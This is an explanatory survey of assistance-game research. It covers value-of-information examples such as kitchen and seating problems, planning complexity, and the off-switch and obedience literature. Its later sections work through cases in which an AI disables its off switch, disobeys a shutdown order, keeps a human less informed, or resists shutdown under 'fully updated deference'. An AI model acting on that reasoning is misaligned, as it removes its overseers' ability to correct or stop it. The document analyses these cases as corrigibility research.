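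In *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025) solve the equation for a gambler who repeatedly chooses between two coins without knowing which of two states the world is in. In one of their examples, the first coin wins 70% of the time in one state and 30% in the other, while the second wins 45% and 55% of the time. The first coin reveals more about the state, so the optimal policy is sometimes to choose it even when the second is more likely to win the next toss. This holds for a wider range of beliefs when $\gamma$ is higher, because the gambler has longer to profit from the information. Even with only two tosses and no discounting, the gambler should start with the first coin if the state that favours it has a probability above 0.43, compared with 0.5 for a single toss.

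### Asking now or later

In the kitchen example at $p=0.5$, the payoffs are still 10 and −10, and asking still gets a truthful answer but reduces the payoff by 2. Now, however, the assistant can start on the shared ingredients before it asks. The user works at the same time and, whichever dish it is, has a 0.6 probability of reaching for something only that dish needs before the assistant has to commit to a dish.

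Waiting is better because the assistant then has to ask only if the user's work reveals nothing, which has probability 0.4. Its expected loss is $0.4\times2=0.8$, compared with 2 if it asks at once.

Now suppose a late question also delays the cooking, which adds a loss of 4. The expected loss from waiting is then $0.4\times(2+4)=2.4$, so the assistant should ask at once.

| Plan | Expected reward if a late question causes no delay | Expected reward if the delay costs 4 |
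|---|---|---|
| Ask at once | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, then ask if still unsure | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Wait, then guess if still unsure | 6 | 6 |

If the user's work reveals the goal with probability $w$, a question reduces utility by $c$ and the delay reduces it by $d$, waiting is better than asking immediately when $(1-w)(c+d)<c$. With $w=0.6$ and $c=2$, this holds for any $d$ below 3.

The myopic rule gets the first case wrong. Under this rule, the answer is worth 10, because an assistant that had to choose a dish immediately would otherwise be guessing. The assistant therefore asks, since 10 is more than the 2 it loses by asking. But an assistant that keeps working can expect 9.2 of that 10 without an answer now, so the answer adds only 0.8, which is less than 2. In the second case the answer adds 2.4, so the question is worth asking.

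The probability of 0.6 comes from the user model, and an error in it does more harm when late questions carry a large loss. If the true probability is 0.3, waiting has an expected loss of 1.4 without a delay, which is still less than the loss from asking at once. With the delay, the expected loss of waiting is 4.2.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) expect users in many tasks to reveal their goals quickly, even while the assistant does nothing. They argue that an assistant can do well in those tasks without planning to gather information. Their experiments included no questions, but they believe an assistant could handle questions by looking only a few steps ahead. That is true of the timing example, where the assistant only has to compare asking now with asking one step later.

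### Two answers that are worthless apart

An assistant that follows a myopic rule can also ask too little. Suppose it is seating two dinner guests. Each guest supports one of two rival football teams, with equal probability and independently of the other guest. The user wants them side by side if they support the same team and far apart if they don't. The right arrangement is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. The assistant can message each guest to ask which team they support, but each message subtracts 2 from the total.

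Without asking, either arrangement has an expected reward of 0. After one guest has replied, the other is still equally likely to support either team, so the chance that they agree is still one half and the expected reward is still 0. One answer alone therefore adds nothing, and an assistant following a myopic rule won't ask for it, because each question subtracts 2 from the reward. Two answers reveal whether the guests agree, which raises the expected reward to 10. Subtracting 4 for the two questions leaves a net value of 6.

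Solving the Bellman equation backwards gives this plan. After one reply, asking a second question guarantees a payoff of 10, minus 2 for asking, so having one reply is worth 8. Asking the first question also subtracts 2, so the starting position is worth 6 instead of 0.

A rule that looks two questions ahead would solve this problem but fail on a longer one. If the right decision depended on whether an even number of four such facts were true, three answers would be worth nothing, while all four would leave a net value of 2. The myopic rule's failure also depends on each guest being about equally likely to support either team. If each were 70% likely to support the home team, one reply would be worth 2.4, and the myopic rule would start asking. If the assistant could ask someone whether the two guests support the same team, it would need only one question and would be left with a net value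 of 8.

Each reply removes one bit of uncertainty about the guests, so an information bonus of more than two points per bit would get a myopic assistant to send the first message, after which the second is obviously worthwhile. The same bonus would also make the assistant ask about things that don't affect its choice, such as the user's favourite spice.

Economists call pieces of information like these complements. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, use the word only for pairs in which each signal becomes more valuable when the other is available, whatever the decision. The guests' replies don't meet that standard, because if the assistant only had to name one guest's team and could choose which guest, the second reply would add nothing.

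Myopic rules have remained popular because the full calculation grows so fast. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, by Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, explains that choosing the best next test requires considering every possible sequence of observations, so practitioners assumed they would make only one more. With 20 yes/no questions, each of which may be unasked, answered yes or answered no, the assistant must plan for about 3.5 billion situations. *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, by Chen, Javdani and colleagues, describes myopic approximations as known to perform poorly and proposes an efficient method that plans further ahead and comes provably close to the optimum.

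### Small amounts of information

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a theorem in 1984 that gives a more general reason to expect trouble with small steps. The theorem assumes that the amount of information can be measured by a single number, with zero for none, and gives conditions under which the first small amount has a marginal value of zero. Unless the information is useless in every quantity, its value must then rise at an increasing rate over some range. Economists call this a nonconcavity because it departs from the usual pattern, in which each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before.

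*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) gives conditions under which a little information, starting from none, does not change the expected reward to a first approximation. There are finitely many states and signals, the probabilities of the signals change smoothly as information increases from zero, and the best response to each signal moves continuously away from one decision that is best without information. Near zero, every signal therefore leads to almost the same decision. A little more information moves probability from one signal to another, but the total stays at one, so the effects on the expected reward nearly cancel.

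In the kitchen example with $p=0.75$, raising the reliability of the answer from 0.5, which is pure noise, to 0.75 adds no value, but every increase beyond that does. Suppose the assistant can buy reliability at a price of $k$ for each tenth above 0.5. A fully reliable answer is worth 5 and costs $5k$, so the assistant should buy full reliability if $k$ is below 1 and none if $k$ is above 1. Chade and Schlee list this kind of jump among the theorem's consequences. As the price of information changes, demand for it shifts abruptly, and nobody buys a small amount.

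Repeating a question can have the same effect. At $p=0.85$, a single 80% reliable answer is worth nothing, but if the errors are independent, two replies of "soup" would change the assistant's decision. The assistant can ask once and check only if it hears "soup", which is worth 1.24 before subtracting any penalty for asking. If each question carries a penalty of 0.5, the average penalty is 0.65, so the plan is worth following, although an assistant using a myopic rule would never ask the first question.

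The dinner guests are a different case because both seating plans are equally good at the start. Chade and Schlee explain that the theorem can fail when more than one decision is initially best, because a tiny change in belief can then decide between them. A hint that was only 55% reliable about whether the guests agree would be worth 1, but one guest's reply is worthless because it contains no evidence on that point.

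Increasing returns still appear if the assistant asks both guests and their replies are unreliable. When each reply is correct with probability 0.6, the comparison between them is correct with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, and asking both is worth 0.4. If that probability rises to 0.9 for each reply, asking both is worth 6.4. So the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Radner and Stiglitz noted that the generality of their result depends on how one measures information. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) measures it by how far the belief is expected to move, for example by the expected fall in entropy, and lets the decision maker choose the most useful information of a given amount. The value of information is then concave in its amount, and even the first small amount is worth something.

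This works because a small amount of information can take the form of a small chance of a decisive answer. At $p=0.75$, a reply that is 70% reliable removes 0.09 bits of uncertainty and is worth nothing. A one-in-ten chance of learning the truth removes slightly less, 0.08 bits, but is worth 0.5. Whitmeyer shows that if someone hostile chooses the information instead, small amounts are worthless at almost every starting belief.

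An assistant that can choose its questions is closer to the favourable case, but each question interrupts the user just as much however little information it is likely to yield. This holds even if the question has only a one-in-ten chance of getting an answer. If an interruption lowers utility by 2, the assistant would not ask a question with an expected benefit of 0.5.

### Keeping options open until the user speaks

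Sometimes the assistant can neither ask nor learn by watching, and the user will explain what they want only later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) calls this a delayed specification assistance game. The user reveals the whole reward function at a random time $t$ and does nothing else that affects the task. Until then, the assistant's belief stays at the prior. The paper's examples are a driver between customers, who waits where many likely passengers would be easy to reach, and an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

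Once it knows the reward function, the assistant simply does what is best for it. The problem is what to do until then. Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)+\gamma^t\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,V^*(s_t;\theta),$$

where $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward of a state under the prior and $V^*(s_t;\theta)$ is what the assistant could achieve from state $s_t$ if it knew $\theta$. The first part is reward earned while the assistant is still ignorant. The second is its ability, averaged over everything the user might turn out to want, to do well from wherever it has ended up. An action that ruins one of the dishes lowers the second part even if it raises the first.

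If the user has the same probability $\rho$ of speaking at every step, the problem becomes much easier to solve. The assistant can treat it as an ordinary Markov decision process, with nothing hidden, in which each state has the reward

$$R'(s)=(1-\rho)\,\bar R(s)+\rho\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,V^*(s;\theta)$$

and the discount factor is $(1-\rho)\gamma$. The more likely the user is to speak soon, the more the assistant should care about keeping its options open. If the designer knows only that the user will speak after about ten steps on average, Turner and colleagues recommend $\rho=0.1$.

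Suppose the sandwich has probability 0.75, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the assistant cannot undo a dish once it has begun. Making the sandwich now has an expected reward of 5. Waiting for the user to speak leads to a certain 10, but later, and is worth

$$\frac{10\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}.$$

This is 6.6 at $\rho=0.1$, so the assistant should wait, but 4.9 at $\rho=0.05$, so it should make the sandwich. If it could also ask a question that reduced its reward by 2 and got an immediate answer, asking would leave it with 8. Waiting in silence would be better only if the user had more than a 21% chance of speaking at each step.

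Turner and colleagues developed the game to explain methods that discourage an AI system from causing side effects. They tested one such method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. In one small grid world, the agent had to reach a square without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. They stopped the agent after ten steps and gave it a new reward function, repeating this with 1,000 random ones. The penalised agent did better than an ordinary one on 78% of them. In a second grid world, where the agent had to avoid bumping into a person, it did better on only 49%, and they could not explain the difference. The results suggest that the penalty can preserve options, but Turner and colleagues had not derived it, or any other existing method, as a solution to their game.

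The game also assumes that the assistant's actions do not affect when the user speaks. Turner and colleagues warn that outside the game, an agent that increases its own ability to achieve things may also become able to stop people from correcting it, or may wander out of their reach.

### How hard the best plan is to compute

A fixed chance of hearing from the user makes planning easy, but planning is hard in general. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) study hidden-goal problems, the POMDPs that result from fixing a user model. They prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest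 of these, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

The result holds even if the assistant's and the user's actions have entirely predictable effects, because the user's choices can still be random. For POMDPs in general, predictable effects make the question easier (NP-complete).

In their full proof, Fern and colleagues turn a logical formula into an assistance problem. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and two sides take turns setting its variables. The user picks one clause at random as a secret goal and sets one side's variables by coin flips. The assistant sets the others and earns a reward of 1 if the secret clause comes out true. It can guarantee this reward only if it can make every clause true whatever the user does, and deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

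Such a user's actions reveal nothing about the goal until the end, when it is too late for the assistant to use the information. Fern and Tadepalli call these cases "quite pathological", so they looked for a class of problems closer to real assistance. In a helper-action problem, the assistant offers help, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder, before each of the user's actions. If the offer fits an action the user considers good, the user accepts it and both gain 1. Otherwise, the user ignores it and carries on without penalty.

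Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random. But a simple myopic policy does well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the user has done so far, and makes the offer that would suit the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability. This policy's regret is measured against an assistant that knows the goal from the start. That assistant's offers are always accepted, so regret is the number of rejected offers. Fern and Tadepalli prove that the expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior over goals, in bits.

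Every rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offered action suited goals holding at least half of that probability, the rejection rules those goals out. If it suited less than half, the action the user took instead also suited less than half, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable action. Only the goals that fit the user's action then remain. After $n$ rejections, at most $2^{-n}$ of the original probability is left. The true goal is never ruled out, so its prior probability $b(\theta)$ is at most $2^{-n}$, which means $n$ cannot exceed $\log_2(1/b(\theta))$. The average of this limit over all goals, weighted by their prior probabilities, is the entropy of the prior.

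With 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most ten bad suggestions, however long the task. Fern and Tadepalli construct a problem in which any assistant makes, on average, at least half as many bad suggestions as the bound allows, so no policy can do much better in every such problem. They leave open whether the remaining gap can be closed. If the assistant treats all goals as equally likely when they aren't, it still makes no more than $\log_2|\Theta|$ bad suggestions. When each goal leaves the user only one acceptable action in each state, the myopic policy is exactly optimal.

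These guarantees depend on mistakes being minor and informative. A rejected offer loses the assistant one bonus and works like a free question, since the user's next action rules out at least half of the possibilities. The seating problem has neither property. Each reply lowers the assistant's score, the first reply provides no usable information, and a wrong decision scores 20 points less than a right one. Fern and colleagues also tried myopic methods on more general problems, including two computer games with human players and a tool for finding folders. The methods substantially reduced the users' effort. Searching further ahead improved performance only slightly and took much more computation.

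### Learning over repeated rounds

In all these results, the assistant starts with a model of how the user behaves. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* drops that assumption and studies how well a human and an assistant can learn to work together over $T$ rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The paper compares their performance with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one mapping preferences to human actions and the other mapping human actions to responses. This is a lower standard than the performance of an assistant that knows the goal, because even the best pair can communicate only through the human's actions.

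The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both players. Over $T$ rounds, they earn at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of what the best pair would have earned, minus a regret term that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The regret per round shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, by a factor of ten over 10,000 rounds, so if the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human communicate a new policy to the assistant through a sequence of actions, the regret grows only as $T^{1/2}$, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

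No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the optimum unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses games in which the human's actions serve only as messages and each response by the assistant satisfies some set of preferences. With $k$ messages, the assistant can use at most $k$ different responses, and the human and assistant do best when those responses together satisfy as many preferences as possible. Choosing the responses is a well-known problem that is hard even when the solution only has to beat 63% of the optimum by a fixed margin, however small.

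The guarantee depends heavily on the human, who has to follow a particular learning algorithm. The algorithm computes policies for both players, and the human plays their own half, changing it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant needs to know much less, but it sees the reward after each round, which it would not in the standard assistance game. The guarantee also excludes preferences that depend on earlier play. If an adversary chooses them that way in one game with three preferences and two human actions, the players lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they learn.

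A round ends after each player has acted once, so the assistant never has to decide whether to ask now or later. The paper leaves longer interactions under a single fixed preference as an open problem.

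## Deferring to the human as a way of gathering information

An assistant that has chosen a plan can ask "Shall I go ahead?" before it starts. Like any other answer, the reply gives information about what the user wants, but it also decides whether the assistant proceeds. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of question to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The paper shows that a machine unsure of its goal can also have a reason to leave its off switch working.

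### The off-switch game

The assistant has one candidate action, which is worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant can bypass the human and act at once, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human, who either lets it go ahead, which yields $U$, or switches it off, which yields 0.

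In the model, the assistant decides whether the switch will work. Hadfield-Menell told Filan on the podcast AXRP that the aim was to measure the incentive to bypass oversight, which required an option without oversight.

A rational human lets the action go ahead only if $U$ is positive. Waiting therefore yields $\max(U,0)$ whatever $U$ turns out to be, and its expected value is $\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]$. Without waiting, the assistant has to choose between acting and switching off on its current belief, which gives $\max(\mathbb E[U],0)$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. The difference is

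$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb E[U],0)=\min\big\{\mathbb E[\max(-U,0)],\ \mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\big\}.$$

If the assistant would otherwise act, the gain from deferring, $\Delta$, is the expected harm that the human's veto prevents. If it would otherwise switch off, $\Delta$ is the expected benefit that the human's approval makes possible. $\Delta$ is strictly positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result applies the theorem that free information never has negative value to information about the sign of $U$.

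Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. At $p=0.6$, acting is worth $6-4=2$. Waiting is worth 6, because the human approves the action in the 60% of cases where it is worth 10 and stops it in the rest. The assistant should therefore wait if waiting itself lowers the value by less than 4. In general, waiting adds $10\min(p,1-p)$. That is half the value of a truthful answer to "Soup or sandwich?", because a user who vetoes the action gets nothing, while a user who answers the question gets the meal they want.

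Deferring gives the assistant useful information only if the human's choice depends on $U$. If lightning hit the switch independently of $U$, and the action went ahead with probability $r$, waiting would be worth $r\,\mathbb E[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. An assistant that models the human as this kind of random event therefore has no reason to leave the switch alone.

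The incentive also shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. If its belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 10, waiting for a rational human adds about 3.1. With a standard deviation of 1, waiting adds less than 0.01.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an assistant that received a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. A designer might be tempted to make the assistant more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait. But this reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. A human can veto a bad proposal, but an assistant that has learned nothing about the human cannot tell which action to propose.

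### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$10p(1-\varepsilon)-10(1-p)\varepsilon=10(p-\varepsilon),$$

while acting is worth $20p-10$. If waiting costs nothing, it is better than acting exactly when $\varepsilon<1-p$. An assistant that acts without asking is wrong with probability $1-p$, so it should wait only for a human who is wrong less often than that.

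| Probability that the action is good | Best without waiting | Waiting, no errors | Waiting, 5% errors | Waiting, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

At $p=0.95$, an error rate of 5% removes the incentive to wait. If the assistant is completely certain, any error rate above zero makes waiting worse than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the assistant estimates the human's preferences from a signal. If the human in that model is not fully rational, the assistant leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

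Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

The threshold is $1-p$ only when gains and losses are the same size. If the bad outcome is worth −20 instead of −10, acting at $p=0.95$ is worth 8.5 and waiting for a human with a 5% error rate is worth almost 9. The assistant should then wait for any human who errs less than about 9.5% of the time.

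People may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about $U$ and any pattern of errors, and show that the assistant's best choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability $p^+$ that the action is good, its average value $e^+$ when good and $e^-$ when bad, the probability $\varepsilon^+$ that the human stops a good action, and the probability $\varepsilon^-$ that the human lets a bad one through. The condition they print for preferring to act contains an algebraic slip, but the expected values in their proof imply that acting is better than waiting when

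$$p^+\,\varepsilon^+\,e^+>(1-p^+)(1-\varepsilon^-)\,|e^-|.$$

The left side is the expected reward lost to mistaken vetoes, and the right side is the expected harm prevented by correct ones. Suppose the human lets half of all bad actions through but stops only 2% of good ones. At $p^+=0.95$ and stakes of 10, the expected loss from mistaken vetoes is 0.19 and the expected harm prevented is 0.25, so the assistant should wait. It would gain nothing by waiting for a human who makes both kinds of error 5% of the time.

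Errors may also be rarer when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which the human here approves the action with probability $\pi(U)=1/(1+e^{-U/\tau})$, and a larger $\tau$ means a less reliable human. At $\tau=3.4$, the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, but 43% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. If the assistant's belief is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from waiting is

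$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. The subtracted term is what the assistant would lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random. The other term is what it gains because the human becomes more likely to approve as $U$ rises. When $\mu=0$ the assistant has no best guess to lose, and waiting is best at any finite $\tau$.

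### Orders from an imperfect human

In the off-switch game, the human can only approve or veto. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated game in which the human orders a particular action each round and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot learns about the reward parameter from the orders, including those it disobeys.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot that acts on its Bayesian estimate of the human's preferences does at least as well on average, in every round, as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. Any advantage over the obedient robot must come from disobedience, because following an order produces the same result for both. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only orders that are best for the human. When the human is less rational,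 the robot's eventual advantage is larger, but it takes longer to reach because the orders are noisier evidence of the human's preferences.

All this assumes that the robot's model is right. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few of the features that determine the human's reward, and gave others irrelevant extra features. The robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and still reached the largest possible advantage. Those with missing features obeyed too little, and could do worse than if they had followed orders.

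A robot that is missing a feature can mistake a sensible order for an error. Suppose the robot knows about two features, and three actions score $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ on them. The middle action is never the unique best choice, whatever weights the human puts on the features. A human who orders it may be responding to something the robot cannot represent, but the order looks like a mistake to the robot.

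Milli and colleagues use this symptom as a warning sign. Their robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, then checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. If it would have disobeyed too many, it concludes that its model is probably missing something and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the rest. The check relies on a simpler robot that ignores its prior and picks the preferences that best explain the orders. If any robot of this general kind would follow a first order, so would this one, so frequent disobedience in the check suggests that its model is missing something. There is no such simple test for a fully Bayesian robot. Misjudging how rational the human is can also change the fully Bayesian robot's choices, but not the simpler robot's.

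### Errors in the assistant's own model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a programming mistake that no order can correct. The assistant can take a safe path worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 if $\theta=0$ and −50 if $\theta=1$. The two values of $\theta$ are equally likely, and the human knows which is true. One time in ten, the assistant has a sign error in its reward function and values the risky path at 2 if $\theta=0$ and 54 if $\theta=1$.

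With the error, the assistant rates the risky path above the safe one whatever it believes about $\theta$, so it can ignore the human's orders even when it interprets them perfectly. In 5% of cases the error is present and $\theta=1$, which subtracts 2.5 from the expected reward. The human can never gain more than 2, so the assistant does more harm than good on average, whatever orders the human gives.

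Adding an off switch doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to obey it, because the faulty assistant values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54. If the programmers hard-code shutdown instead, the human can order the safe path and switch off any assistant that ignores the order, which gives an expected reward of 0.9.

The improvement disappears if the assistant can take a route on which the switch doesn't work. Carey tries to remove the incentive to take that route by giving the assistant, when it shuts down, the reward it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the assistant's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly, for example because the assistant can put the switch's parts to another use.

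The theorems about deference do not cover these cases because they assume that the assistant has the correct posterior over $\theta$. Carey argues that people need an off switch precisely when something like this has gone wrong, so the switch should work even if parts of the prior or reward function are wrong. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and an assistant with no incentive to remove it.

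Carey also shows how an error can get past Milli and colleagues' check. Suppose the assistant treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one when it acts by itself. It predicts every order correctly during the trial period, passes the check, and then does the wrong thing indefinitely, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

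Even with a correct model and a rational human, an assistant may do better by not always waiting. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant has some code to do the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

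| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. The human can then do no better than approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. In the best plan, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that a request means modern code, and again approves only on version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75. Running legacy code without asking risks a loss of 1, but it lets the assistant use waiting as a signal.

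Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, as in the original game. If the human knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't, never waiting is optimal. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, always waiting is optimal if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the assistant should run one of two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the human is in control less often.

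If the assistant can tell the human everything it sees, always waiting is again optimal. But if it can report only part of what it sees, letting it say more can make waiting less worthwhile. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

These plans require close coordination, and finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a human who draws no conclusions from being asked. In that case, giving the human better information can lower the payoff, which could give the assistant an incentive to keep the human less informed.

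### More rounds, and a cost for asking

The original game lasts one round, so an assistant that shuts down gives up no later rounds. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds, with one harmful and one useful action. The assistant proposes the harmful one, and the human tells it to shut down. The assistant correctly concludes that the action is bad, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing for now, and propose the other action next.

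Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down". A human who wants to hear another proposal will then say "wait". An order to shut down therefore implies that nothing the assistant could propose is worth having, so the assistant no longer has a reason to disobey it.

This again relies on a human who doesn't make mistakes, which is less plausible when the assistant proposes a plan with many steps. The assistant could ask for approval of one small step at a time, but then longer tasks require more interruptions. A household robot that checks before picking up each mug will never do anything its owner objects to, but it will be practically useless. An assistant that takes this into account will ask only when the expected benefit justifies interrupting the human, but it would still stop if the human told it to.

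Freedman and Gleave conclude that small, reasonable changes to the game can break the guarantee. They note that their disobedient assistants mostly pause or look for more information and rarely go ahead with what the human has just forbidden, but they do not prove that assistants in these games will usually fail so mildly. They suggest treating willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree.

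### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the assistant can learn about $U$ only through the human's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. With another source of information, the assistant might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

*Problem of Fully Updated Deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns this possibility into a general objection. An assistant that is unsure which of several goals is right may prefer to let humans shut it down, if they know the right goal and will pursue it reasonably well. But it may prefer even more to learn the goal by observing them and then pursue it itself. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer. If it can predict this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down before it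 finishes learning.

This could happen in a variant of the off-switch game. Suppose again that the proposed action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, but that whenever it is bad, some other action would be worth 10. If a veto would shut the assistant down for good, it expects 6 from waiting. If it disables the switch, gives up $k$ to find out which action the human wants, and then takes that action, it expects $10-k$. It should therefore disable the switch whenever $k$ is below 4.

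Trying to prevent this by making the assistant believe that it cannot learn the goal by watching people would also remove its reason to defer, according to the essay. If human behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, the assistant has no reason to think that people will pursue the goal well after shutting it down.

If the assistant's model is correct, resisting shutdown in this example is good for the human, who gets $10-k$ instead of 6. Hadfield-Menell accepted in the interview with Filan that the assistant does not need an off switch if the designers set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty has really gone. If the human's preferences changed over time, which the standard game rules out, the assistant would also have a continuing reason to pay attention to the human.

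The designers, though, have to consider that the assistant's model may be wrong. Suppose that learning is free and that the assistant has a probability $m$ of confidently settling on an action worth −10. Disabling the switch is then worth $10-20m$ to the human, so a working switch is better if $m$ is above 20%. If the wrong action is worth −1,000, a working switch is better if $m$ is above 0.4%. The assistant leaves $m$ out of its calculation because it computes every probability from that same model.

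Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) contains a short exchange on this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell replies that an assistant with a broad prior would gradually learn what people want, and would act cautiously and ask permission in the meantime. He says it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero, and could stay on to observe people without asking only if it were certain they wouldn't mind.

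Yudkowsky answers that the assistant will stop investigating, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects the drawbacks of gathering more evidence to outweigh the benefit. It will then maximise the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects that for any learning rule people currently know how to write down, this average will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce a machine that does what people want, but even that machine would not let anyone edit the rule.

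According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question between Russell and Yudkowsky is whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct. Russell must assume that the prior includes the true preferences, or something close enough, and that the user model interprets people's behaviour well enough for the assistant to find them. Yudkowsky must assume that designers will fall far short of this, and that the assistant will be capable enough to foresee its future learning and to resist shutdown until that learning has happened.

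Russell adds that if the assistant maximised a goal that differed from the true one by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. This is roughly right if the two goals assign nearly the same value to every outcome the assistant could bring about. It does not follow if the assistant's goal leaves out something that people care about, even if the goal is otherwise accurate. Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses.

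In a comment on the post about fragility, Gleave also attributes the problem to the model. An assistant convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream may explain away a request for chocolate as a bias against admitting to plain tastes. If it were still uncertain, the same request could change its mind. Another commenter argues that human irrationality does little harm if the assistant knows exactly what form it takes, but the assistant may not be able to learn this from behaviour alone. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that when a person does something that looks irrational, an assistant cannot always tell by watching whether they have made a mistake or care about something it has overlooked.

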